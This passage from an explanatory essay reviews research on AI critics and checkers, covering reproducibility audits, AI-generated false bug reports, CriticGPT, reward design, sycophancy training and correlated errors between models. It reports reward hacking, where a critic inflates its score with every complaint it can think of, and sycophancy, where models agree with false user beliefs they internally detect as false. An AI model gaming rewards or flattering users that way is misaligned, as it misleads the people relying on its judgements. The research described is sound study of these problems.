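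*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes an audit that let authors respond. Authors first filled in a checklist saying which results their code could reproduce and under what conditions. Before the conference published their 36 papers, an AI agent used the code to try to reproduce 133 of the tables and figures. Human reviewers then decided which of the agent's concerns to pass on.

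The agent failed to reproduce 85 results but judged that 68 of those failures didn't justify asking the authors for anything. For example, privacy rules may prevent authors from sharing their data, or a full run may take too long. The agent also judged that three of the 48 successful checks needed an explanation or a repair. An agent that treated every failed run as an error would have sent the authors many unjustified objections.

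After human review, 20 concerns about ten papers reached the authors, including missing code, programs that crashed and differences between the code and the paper. The authors replied with corrections, extra material or explanations, and the reviewers eventually closed all 20. These outcomes are better evidence than the auditors' own opinion, but not every closed concern was a confirmed error, because some needed only an explanation. The conference refused to publish papers with unresolved concerns, so authors had a reason to make changes even if they disagreed with the objection.

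Dong and colleagues mention other audits in which authors confirmed problems and corrected their papers or code. In one initiative, the organisers had to withdraw a claim that a paper's result was wrong, because the attempt to reproduce it had compared running times in different units.

### False reports and security flaws

Software maintainers receive objections as bug reports. Somebody has to investigate a reported security flaw promptly, because ignoring a real one could be dangerous. Plausible but false reports therefore waste a lot of time.

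The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, used to pay people who reported genuine security flaws. Citing posts by curl's Daniel Stenberg, Agarwal (2026) writes in *Refute-or-Promote* that the project permanently closed this bug bounty after AI-generated reports pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. In March 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, paused another one because AI had increased the number of reports beyond what people could sort.

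The bounty probably contributed to the problem. It rewards confirmed flaws, and sending a false report takes little effort when a model writes it. The sender can profit even if nearly all the reports are wrong, because the maintainers are the ones who have to check them.

Yet models have also found many real flaws. In January 2026, the security company AISLE reported 12 in OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet depends on. According to Agarwal, AISLE has reported more than 100 flaws in total but has not published its false-positive rate. Without that rate, readers can't tell how much checking the findings required.

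### Agents with orders to disprove

Agarwal tried to filter out the false reports before they reached the maintainers. Over 31 days, he had models look for defects in seven targets, including security libraries, compilers and the official standard for the C++ programming language. He then told other models to disprove each suspected defect. These models were assigned critics, but they were criticizing the defect reports rather than the software itself.

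In the final form of the method, one model first argues that a suspected defect is real, and two others argue that it isn't. The two opponents see only the claim, so the first model's reasoning can't influence them. The claim fails if either opponent gives a refutation based on the actual code. Remaining claims go through a second, larger round, then a practical test where possible, and finally review by a critic from a different model family.

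The models rejected about 135 of roughly 171 suspected defects (79%). Outside experts later accepted many of the project's findings. For example, four security flaws received official identifiers, and the C++ standards committee accepted a correction to the standard.

The rejection rate doesn't show how well the critics distinguished real defects from false ones, because Agarwal didn't measure how many of the rejected claims were correct. A critic that rejected four out of five claims at random would have a similar rate. He did find one real defect that every reviewer had dismissed because they saw no practical way for an attacker to exploit it. Another model, assigned to look for a way to exploit the defect rather than argue against one, found one. Agarwal reinstated the finding, which later became one of the four recognised flaws.

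The opposite error had occurred during the first campaign on OpenSSL. More than 80 agents took part, and ten dedicated reviewers unanimously confirmed a serious flaw that didn't exist. They had all made the same wrong assumption about how the program would behave, and a fresh copy of the model exposed it by compiling the program and running three test cases. Some of the agents had been told to disprove the flaw, so an instruction to object didn't guarantee an objection even when one was justified.

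Agarwal responded by requiring a practical test before reporting any security flaw. The test succeeded where the reviewers had failed because its result depended on how the program behaved rather than on how convincing the argument sounded. Many models can share an assumption, so asking more of them may only produce more agreement with it.

Tests can also mislead. In a later campaign, a test program appeared to confirm a flaw in a library, but it had detected the result of its own calculation instead of the library's behaviour. A test that fails to trigger a flaw also doesn't prove the program is safe, because another input might trigger it.

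Some objections can't be tested this way. The C++ standard is a document, so Agarwal had to compare its wording with how different compilers behaved or rely on the committee's judgement. In one case, several models confirmed a supposed defect that turned out to be a deliberate choice. That choice was recorded only in the list of changes between two versions of a proposal, so reasoning about the standard's text could not have revealed it.

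The study can't show how much the orders to disprove contributed. One expert ran it, chose the targets and sometimes overruled the models. He wrote down many of the rules only after something had gone wrong, and he assigned most of the rejections to stages in retrospect. The later version of the method rejected 25 of 30 suspected defects in two libraries, close to the overall rate, but the sample is small. He also never ran the process with one part removed. Simply asking models whether each defect was real, then applying the same compulsory test, might have worked as well.

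### Checking mathematics

A counterexample can test a mathematical argument much as running a program can test a claim about software. If a theorem says that something holds in every case, one case where it fails refutes the theorem, no matter who proposed the counterexample or why.

In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) assigned one model to develop economic theory and another to break it. The problem was how to design charges and rewards that would discourage students from choosing easy courses and teachers from giving generous grades. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed results, Codex (an OpenAI system running GPT-5.5) attacked them, and Koren decided which attacks were justified. He also compared some of the results with simulated data.

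Codex overturned three of Claude's claims. It gave a counterexample with two students and two courses, showing that a property Claude had claimed for every outcome held only on average. Claude had also said that the charges and rewards would always cancel out, but Codex proved that in some cases they couldn't. The third correction was milder, as Codex showed that a special step Claude considered necessary wasn't.

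Codex also made many false objections. It treated standard conventions as mistakes, objected to a lack of generality that the problem didn't need, and overstated the importance of unusual special cases. Koren found that valid objections gave a concrete counterexample or identified a specific step that didn't follow, while false ones were typically complaints about conventions or missing technical conditions. He still recommends checking the algebra before accepting or dismissing any objection.

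For comparison, Koren had Claude work on the same problem alone, without a second model or any simulation. That version looked the most finished and had been checked the least. He tried each method on only one problem, did not count the false objections, and warns that the mathematics in his draft is still unverified. His experience shows that an assigned critic can find errors its partner missed, but not whether a neutral request to check the proof would have revealed them too.

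There is stronger evidence that AI can find errors in mathematics written by people. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed to test AI models. In May 2026, its publisher, Epoch AI, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of these flags were valid and began a full human review.

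Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the corrected version released a month later, lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. The problems had passed expert review, so their errors were natural ones that specialists had missed. Epoch doesn't say how many of the 147 were flagged by the AI, how many were found by people without it, or how many of its flags the human reviewers dismissed, so the AI's detection rate and its share of false flags are unknown.

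## Can training make a critic object only when something is wrong?

An instruction to find faults affects one conversation, but training changes how a model tends to behave in all of them. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many replies, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and the kinds of reply that receive high rewards become more likely. A critic trained this way learns to object in the kinds of cases where objecting was rewarded more than staying silent. How readily it objects therefore depends on how heavily the scoring rule penalizes false objections.

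### The price of a false objection

Suppose a critic earns 1 for an objection that names a real error, loses c for a false one and gets 0 for silence. If p is the probability that its objection is right, objecting earns on average

p − c(1 − p),

which is better than silence when p > c / (1 + c).

If false objections carry no penalty (c = 0), the critic should object whenever it has any chance of being right. If c is 1, it should object only when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and if c is 4, only when it is more than 80% likely. Someone who wants to hear only objections that are at least 90% likely to be right should set c to 9.

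A model whose only job is to find faults can learn to say nothing about a report it judges sound, and its objections would then count as genuine dissent.

The three invented critics introduced at the start show how much the choice of c matters. They reviewed 1,000 conclusions, 100 of them wrong, and their total scores would be as follows.

| Critic | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant objector | 100 | −800 | −3,500 |
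| Ordinary critic | 70 | −20 | −290 |
| Careful critic | 70 | 52 | −2 |
| Critic that never objects | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When false objections carry no penalty, the constant objector scores highest. At c = 4, even the careful critic scores slightly lower than one that never objects, because just under 80% of its objections are right. It could score higher by dropping its least certain objections, but a critic that can't tell which those are would do best to stop objecting. Training a weak critic with a heavy penalty may therefore produce one that approves everything.

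Researchers can reduce this risk by planting errors so that objections succeed more often during training, but this distorts the threshold in another way. If half the training texts are flawed and c is 1, the critic should object whenever the evidence is even slightly more typical of flawed work than of sound work. If it applies the same standard where only one conclusion in ten is wrong, its weakest objections will be right only about 10% of the time. To make it object there only when the chance of error is at least 50%, researchers would have to train it with c = 9.

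Training also needs a judge to decide which objections are true. Suppose the judge recognises every true objection but also accepts 30% of the false ones. With c = 1, a false objection reduces the critic's reward by only 0.4 on average, and the probability of an error above which the critic should object falls from 50% to 29%. If the judge accepts more than half of the false objections, they increase the critic's reward on average, so it should object even when it is certain that the work is correct. With c = 4, this happens only if the judge accepts more than 80% of them.

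### Paying advisers to look for evidence

Economists have studied the related problem of how to make an adviser search for evidence when nobody can see how hard he is searching. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argue for giving opposing causes to different people, as courts do with prosecutors and defence lawyers. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, explain the argument with a decision-maker who can choose option A, option B or the status quo. She chooses an option if she sees evidence only for that option, and keeps the status quo if she sees evidence for both or neither. She can't write the quality of the evidence into a contract, so she pays her advisers according to the decision.

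Suppose a search for either kind of evidence succeeds half the time, and she hires one adviser and pays him whenever she abandons the status quo. If he searches only for evidence in favour of A, he gets paid half the time. If he searches for both kinds, he still gets paid only half the time, because she keeps the status quo when he finds both kinds or neither. So the second search doubles his costs without increasing his pay.

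With two advocates, she can pay each one only if his side wins, which happens when he finds evidence and his opponent doesn't. If each search succeeds with probability x and costs K, an advocate wins with probability x(1 − x), so a payment of K / [x(1 − x)] just covers the cost of searching. In the example, that is 4K.

The cost rises if the search takes time. Beniers and colleagues point out that once one advocate has found evidence, the other can at best restore the status quo. He will stop searching unless the decision-maker also pays him for that result, but then he may get paid without having searched. If the advocates search one after the other, she can base the second one's pay on what the first found. This reduces the overpayment, but the decision takes longer or rests on less evidence.

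The argument supports assigned roles, but it assumes that advocates can't invent evidence. In the economists' model, an advocate for a mistaken cause finds nothing, but a language model assigned to attack a sound report can always write an objection. It would be more like the economists' advocate if it had to support each objection with evidence that is hard to fake, such as an input that makes a program fail.

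In Che and Kartik's *Opinions as Incentives* (2009), the adviser looks for evidence because he sincerely disagrees with the decision-maker. They want the same thing but start with different opinions about the facts. He can hide what he finds but can't falsify it. Suppose the analyst thinks her checkout page raises sales by 8%, her adviser thinks it makes no difference, and each would give a new trial the same weight as their existing opinion. The adviser expects the trial to show no effect, which would lower her estimate to 4%. This gives him a reason to run it, because he believes 4% is closer to the truth. An adviser who already agreed with her wouldn't expect the trial to change her estimate.

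In a 2007 draft, Che and Kartik identify another reason for him to search, which they call avoiding prejudice. If the trial showed a 12% rise, her estimate would go up to 10% and his only to 6%, so he might prefer not to tell her. She knows this, so if he reports nothing, she will suspect he is hiding a result that supports her and move further from his opinion. He can avoid this only by finding something he is willing to show her, so he works harder.

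An adviser who disagrees with the decision-maker hides some evidence from her. Che and Kartik find that a small difference of opinion is still better than none, because the adviser hides very little and has a reason to look for evidence that will persuade her. The benefit disappears if he makes the decision himself. It also depends on the two disagreeing about the facts. An adviser who only prefers a different outcome doesn't expect the evidence to move her in his direction, so he doesn't have this reason to search.

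A contrarian adviser is not always the better choice, however. *When Is a Contrarian Adviser Optimal?* (Evans and Reiche, 2023) compares contrarians, who are biased against the decision-maker's initial choice, with conformists, who are biased towards it. If advisers can obtain only coarse information, the contrarian collects more of it on average and is the better choice. If detailed information is easy to obtain, the better choice depends on how the possible truths are distributed, and the conformist is better when they cluster symmetrically around one most likely value.

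In both *Advocates* and *Opinions as Incentives*, an adviser needs a reason to search because searching takes effort. A language model has no aversion to effort and no ambitions unless its training rewards it as if it had them. These theories are therefore more useful for designing a critic's rewards than for predicting how an existing model will behave. They also concern what an adviser finds, which Nemeth's experiments deliberately held constant.

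### CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to review code written by ChatGPT. The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and explain each one. To keep the bugs hard to find, they asked the contractors to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

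The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered program. They were told to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques that avoided trivial complaints. The researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict these ratings, and then trained CriticGPT to earn high scores from it. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The contractors could check critiques against the inserted bugs. They agreed with one another less when they rated critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on those ratings were much worse at finding bugs. The researchers suspect that the inconsistent ratings produced a worse reward model.

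CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than human contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes reviewing each program. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred critiques written by models to those written by people in 63% of cases. But CriticGPT also invented bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. Critiques that contained more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to include a spurious or trivial claim.

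The training seems to have affected both CriticGPT's threshold and its discrimination. Before the researchers added a further selection step, CriticGPT was more cautious than ChatGPT. More of its complaints were right, but its critiques of code with natural errors could be less comprehensive. However, ChatGPT had received more training overall. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount, CriticGPT wrote critiques that were both more accurate and more complete. A higher threshold alone would have made them more accurate but less complete.

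The selection step let the researchers adjust the balance. For each program, the system generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + b × number of comments.

In the simple reward rule, adding b for every objection lowers the threshold to (c − b) / (1 + c). With c = 1 and b = 0.5, the critic should object above 25% instead of 50%. By changing b, McAleese and colleagues could get more comprehensive critiques with more spurious claims, or the reverse. They didn't know which balance would be best for improving ChatGPT, because testing each setting would have required a separate round of data collection.

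CriticGPT and a person together struck a better balance than CriticGPT alone did at any value of b. Some contractors received CriticGPT's critique as a draft they could edit. They often deleted comments but less often added their own. The resulting critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and had fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, though still more than people produced working alone.

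The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor read the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second contractors rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. So CriticGPT probably found real problems that people had missed, although some contractors may have agreed because the critique was persuasive. But about three quarters of its reports did not substantially lower the rating.

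Newer general-purpose models can review short pieces of work with far fewer false alarms, as Claude Haiku 5.5 did in Mahmud's test of circuit code. That result doesn't show how much training on criticism contributed, because Haiku differs from CriticGPT in many other ways.

### Rewarding the right reasons

Some critics now help to train other models. A generative reward model, for example, reads two answers to the same question, criticises both and chooses between them. Developers often train it by rewarding correct choices. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can train the model poorly, because with only two answers it can easily make the correct choice for a bad reason.

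In one example, a model correctly preferred one of two accounts of the French Revolution. It praised that account's structure and said both were factually correct, although a person had criticised the other account for historical errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the correct choice but gave flawed criticism 26% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 34% of the time.

Wang and colleagues therefore gave models an additional reward when their criticisms matched those a person had written. There are several ways to measure a match. Recall is the share of the person's criticisms that the model also made, and precision is the share of the model's criticisms that the person also made. The F1 score combines the two:

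F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In a trial with 49 examples, recall was the most accurate measure of whether a model's criticism was sound, agreeing with human labels 94% of the time. The researchers still didn't use it as a reward, because it tends to cause reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the job better. Recall doesn't fall when a model adds a criticism that matches nothing, so false objections go unpenalised, as they do when c = 0. A model can therefore maximise its recall by making every complaint it can think of.

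The researchers chose F1 instead and applied it only to core criticisms, leaving out trivial ones. A model received the extra reward if it chose the better answer and its F1 score was above 0.5. This discourages long lists, but it doesn't penalise every false objection. If a person made two core criticisms and the model found both, it could add three false ones and still earn the full reward. It would lose the extra reward if it added a fourth.

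Two small models trained with the extra reward did better than versions trained only on their choices. But the training has two drawbacks for a critic of research papers. A true objection that the person overlooked counts against the model, although finding what people have missed may be the critic's most valuable contribution. Also, one of the two answers is always supposed to be worse, so the model never has to approve work that has no flaws.

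A model can also judge each criticism directly, without human criticisms for comparison, but this was much less reliable in the same trial. GPT-5 mini agreed with the human labels 49% of the time when it judged criticisms directly and 86% of the time when it measured how well they matched a person's core criticisms. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 73% of the time with the first method and 92% with the second. These figures are rough because they come from only 49 examples, but they suggest that training could reward many false objections if the model judging them has no human criticisms to compare them with.

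### Training against agreement

Developers can also try to get genuine dissent by training a general assistant not to be sycophantic. But the assistant may learn to disagree with the user rather than with mistakes. If the user is wrong in every training example, both habits get the same reward.

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests for this overcorrection. In 1,000 cases where a model had answered a question incorrectly, the user suggested the correct answer but added "I am not sure", and the paper reports how often the model accepted it. The table compares this rate with the models' accuracy when a question included the user's mistaken belief. Each cell gives figures for Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, all small models with about 7 billion parameters.

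| Method | Correct despite the user's mistake | Accepted the user's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to think step by step, no training | 4% / 9% / 8% | 75% / 61% / 73% |
| Training on examples of disagreement | 20% / 24% / 22% | 35% / 27% / 47% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 28% / 31% / 37% | 48% / 36% / 50% |
| SMART | 48% / 43% / 50% | 72% / 65% / 80% |

The models trained on examples of disagreement resisted more mistakes than the untrained ones, but they also rejected most of the valid corrections. SMART, the researchers' own method, did much better on both measures. It explores several lines of reasoning and rewards each step for how much that step reduces uncertainty about the correct answer, as well as rewarding a correct final answer. Because the model is rewarded for working out what is true, disagreeing with the user helps only when the user is wrong.

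In the correction test, the user gave no evidence for the suggested answer, so a model could have accepted it out of deference. A model that always agreed with the user would have scored 100%, so the second column is informative only alongside the first.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured what they call unsupported yielding, which is how often four small open models abandoned a correct answer when the user merely insisted on a wrong one. They also measured rational updating, which is how often the models corrected a wrong answer after reading a reference note with evidence for the right one. A critic needs to update rationally because it should withdraw an objection when the author answers it properly.

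They trained the models on pairs of replies, one better than the other. Some pairs taught a model to keep a correct answer under pressure. A separate run added pairs that taught it to accept good evidence, so that it could not succeed by always refusing to change. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points. Less yielding and more updating are improvements.

| Test | Yielding, pressure examples only | Updating, pressure examples only | Yielding, both kinds | Updating, both kinds |
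|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Facts about obscure subjects | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Checking factual claims | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Numerical reasoning | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

The balanced examples made the biggest difference on the fact-checking test. Training only on examples of pressure cut updating by 54 points. With both kinds of example, the model kept most of its resistance to pressure and updated as often as before. But on numerical reasoning, the balanced training made the model more likely to yield.

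Balanced training also had mixed results for the other models. Ma and colleagues still counted a conflict between the two goals on one of the four tests for Gemma, two for the smaller Llama and three for Qwen. Qwen yielded less than the others before training, so it had less to gain. Many of the same components inside the models contributed to both behaviours, which may be why it is hard to reduce one without affecting the other.

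Current commercial models show a similar pattern. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, attributed a suggested answer either to the user or to a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. In half of the questions, the model's original answer was right and the suggestion was wrong, and in the other half the reverse was true. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus also adopted the trustworthy source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet.

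By the usual measure Opus is much less sycophantic, yet it hardly distinguished between a user's opinion and a credible source. This comparison can't show that training against sycophancy was the cause, since Opus may just be more certain of its answers. Shapira and colleagues also gave each model prompts that warned against sycophancy, so they could compare each model with itself. The prompts made models less likely to follow both users and credible sources, and the two effects were closely correlated (0.87 for the commercial models).

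Training may change whether a model reports a mistake without changing whether it detects one. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) tested 12 open models for an internal signal that distinguishes false statements from true ones, and found it even when a model agreed with a user's false belief. When Pandey switched off the components that carry this signal in Gemma-2-2B, the model's sycophancy rate rose from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy at judging isolated statements barely changed.

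Pandey then trained two models to be less sycophantic. Sycophancy fell by 93% in Mistral-7B and by 46% in a version of Gemma-2-2B, while the internal signal remained about as easy to read as before. Both models seem to have become more likely to report errors they had already detected. Rewarding true objections could teach a critic to do the same, but it would not be enough when the critic makes the same mistake as the author and detects no error.

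## Do AI critics share the mistakes of those they check?

A critic that is free to object can still miss a mistake it would have made itself. Suppose the analyst with the new checkout page treats every visit as a separate customer, although many customers return several times. This makes the 8% rise look more certain than it is. If the model she consults learned the same habit from reports like hers, it will make the same mistake in its own assessment, get the same answer and approve.

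Correlated errors are mistakes that two judges make on the same items more often than chance would produce. They limit what anyone gains by adding a second reviewer. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30 of 100 errors. The number they both miss, as a share of all errors, is

p² + φp(1 − p),

where p is the miss rate of each reviewer and φ (phi) is the correlation between their misses. A φ of 0 means that the misses are independent, and a φ of 1 means that the reviewers miss exactly the same errors.

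| Correlation (φ) | Both miss | Only one finds | Both find | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 42 | 49 | 70% |
| 0.39 | 17 | 26 | 57 | 43% |
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 0% |

The last column matters most to an author. If she has already checked her own work, she is the first reviewer, and the errors that remain are the ones she missed. A critic that finds 70% of errors in general may find a much smaller share of these. Tests with planted errors can hide this problem because the author didn't make the errors and never had a chance to remove the easy ones.

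A similar loss occurs when models check each other. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an experiment in which a model checked answers without seeing the correct ones. As the model writing the answers became stronger, the share of wrong answers that the checker rejected fell from 68% to 17%.

### How often models are wrong together

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models on about 14,000 questions from another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. Some of the excess agreement may come from wrong options that would also tempt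 independent test-takers, or from mistakes in the answer key. More accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, even if they came from different developers.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even higher agreement in a test of legal knowledge. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Kim and colleagues also used one model to grade others, marking an answer right if it matched the grader's own. This method overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because it counted shared wrong answers as right.

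To find out what a second critic adds, researchers have to measure whether the two models fail on the same items. They can't infer this from how often the models agree when both are wrong. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a proof is valid, two models that are both wrong always agree, even if they are rarely both wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, did this with nine models from seven developers. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the most common answer among 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converted this into the number of independent votes that would be worth as much as the panel's k correlated ones:

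k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

With nine models, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. On three other tasks, the panel was equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes, and its best member outperformed it on all three.

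### Why another study found little overlap

Peng, Qi and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026). They had models check whether long research reports and records of coding sessions met a stated requirement. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on the reports and 20.6% on the coding sessions.

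These figures are less reassuring than they look, because overlap depends on how often the models are wrong. Suppose overlap means the number of items both models got wrong divided by the number at least one got wrong. Two independent models will often be wrong together by chance if each errs on a third of items, but almost never if both rarely err. The table puts both studies on the same scale.

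| | Kohli, sentence pairs | Peng and colleagues, reports | Peng and colleagues, coding sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error rate | 32% | 7% | 13% |
| Overlap if errors were independent | 19% | 4% | 7% |
| Overlap found | 42% | 16% | 21% |
| Correlation (φ) | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Kohli's overlap and the correlations for Peng and colleagues are calculated from the published figures. The last two columns are approximate because they use error rates derived from balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the requirements the work met and those it didn't.

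An overlap of 16% is about four times what independent models would produce at that error rate, but the correlation is still clearly lower than in Kohli's test. One reason may be that Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous requirements, while people disagreed considerably on most of Kohli's sentence pairs. Peng and colleagues also used newer models.

The models' thresholds may explain more of the difference. On the coding sessions, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as compulsory, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. A false alarm and a miss can't happen on the same item, so the errors of a strict model and a lenient one will overlap little, even if both are poor at spotting the same faults. Someone choosing a second critic needs to know how much the errors overlap on faulty work alone, which the combined figure doesn't show.

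### What pooling gains and what it costs

Critics whose mistakes are partly correlated can still find more errors together than any one of them finds alone. In Litvak's test with 100 planted errors, the best system caught 71, while all 11 systems together caught 93. Running the same model again added nothing, so the gain came from differences between the systems.

The pooled result also shows that the systems were far from independent. If they had been independent, they would have jointly missed about one error in 6,500, the product of their 11 miss rates. They actually missed seven in 100, all of them omissions. Most of the systems were presumably weak at noticing what a paper left out, so adding more of them could do little to catch these errors.

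Litvak didn't measure the work of sorting through pooled comments. The 11 systems made 3,641 comments on ten papers, including duplicates. Independence also increases false alarms when an objection from either critic is enough to reject work. If two critics each reject 10% of correct work, together they reject 19% when their false alarms are independent but only 10% when they always coincide. Requiring both to object would cut the independent critics' false alarms to 1%, but in the table of two reviewers it would also leave 51 of the 100 errors unreported.

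This is why pooling helped so much in Litvak's test and so little in Kohli's. Litvak counted an error as caught if any system named it, while Kohli counted votes. The legal test shows both effects on the same questions. At least one of its 15 models was right on 98.4% of them, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Weighting the votes doesn't reliably recover much of the accuracy lost to correlated errors. Kohli gave more accurate models more weight and tried a method that estimates each model's error pattern, but the reliable methods recovered at most 11% of that loss. Pooling is therefore most useful when someone can check each objection separately, since a correct objection then counts even if only one critic raised it.

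### Personas and different models

The easiest way to get several critics is to give copies of one model different personas. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested this on 23 mostly small open models. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, producing nine answers in total. As a control, the researchers took a majority vote among nine answers written independently. These were the average scores on four sets of mathematics and knowledge questions.

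| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer | 80.4% |
| Debate without personas | 84.4% |
| Debate with very different personas | 81.9% |
| Vote among nine independent answers | 84.8% |

Debate and voting both beat a single answer, which suggests that most of debate's benefit came from having more answers. Adding personas to debate lowered accuracy. To test whether the personas' variety was the cause, Ferreira and colleagues also tried sets of three nearly identical personas. These did even worse than the varied sets, scoring 4 to 7 points below debate without personas on three of the tasks. Variety helped a little, but not enough to offset the harm from using personas at all.

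The personas were deliberately extreme, and one was a Zen master who speaks in riddles. A plain role such as "statistician" might do less harm, but it still wouldn't give the model any knowledge that the other copies lack.

Different models have different knowledge. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models and compared their debates with votes among nine answers from the same three models. The debates scored 88.4% and the votes 89.4%. Debating therefore added nothing to voting, but the comparison doesn't show whether mixing models helps, because both sides used mixed models. In a smaller set of debates, mixed teams overturned 64% of the wrong majorities they started with, compared with 43% for teams made of copies of one model. Across the mixed teams, though, accuracy depended on how capable the members were rather than on how much they differed.

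Those experiments measured how well groups answer questions. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied checking directly, with 37 open models and nine sets of problems. They measured a checker's usefulness as the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the accuracy of all the author's answers. Suppose an author is right 60% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 54 right ones and 16 wrong ones, so its accepted answers are 77% accurate, a gain of 17 points. If the checker shares many of the author's mistakes and accepts 80% of the wrong answers, the gain falls to 3 points.

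The gain from checking was smallest when a model checked its own answers, somewhat larger when it checked another model in its family, and largest when it checked a model from a different family. Across families, checkers accepted more wrong answers the more the two models' solutions resembled each other. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family but slightly less likely to accept them from others. An author who used a strong model to write her report therefore has good reason to have a different one check it.

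This seems inconsistent with Kohli's finding that errors were almost as correlated between models from different developers (0.39) as between models from the same developer (0.44). The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Kohli's study included only two pairs from the same developer, and none of the models was judging another's work. Using a critic from a different model family may protect against a model's preference for reasoning like its own without removing the gaps in knowledge that most models share.

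Lu and colleagues found larger gains on mathematics and logic puzzles than on factual questions. A model can check a completed Sudoku that it couldn't have solved, but it needs much the same knowledge to check a fact as the model that wrote the answer.

### Different evidence, and separate reading

Tools and documents can supply knowledge that neither the author nor the critic had. In Agarwal's project, ten reviewers confirmed a security flaw that did not exist, and a fresh copy then disproved it. The copy presumably had the same habits of thought as the reviewers, but it had a test result that they lacked. Skepthical gained a similar advantage with astrophysics citations by opening the cited papers. Neither case isolates the effect of the tools as carefully as Ferreira and colleagues isolated the effect of personas.

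Critics can also lose whatever independence they had by reading each other's opinions. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a small model debate for three rounds. In the control, each copy reconsidered its answer the same number of times without seeing the others' replies. Debate was only slightly more accurate than a vote on the initial answers. Compared with the control, it also raised the share of questions on which all three copies agreed on a wrong answer, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. After repeated exchanges, the three copies together provided little more than one independent opinion would.

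The copies often appear to have changed their minds before working through the problem. Batra and colleagues forced them to answer after reading the others' replies but before writing any reasoning. When Qwen3.5-9B later changed its answer during a debate, it had already given the new one at this point in 65% of cases, compared with 22% in the control. Much of its reasoning may have justified a decision it had already made. Critics who write their reports before seeing anyone else's avoid this problem, so an editor can treat agreement between them as stronger evidence.

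### Can a critic be independent of people?

Even critics independent of each other could all share a mistake with the people they check. Models learn from text that people wrote, and developers then train many of them on human judgements of their answers. If a field's standard method is wrong, most of the text about it will still present it as correct.

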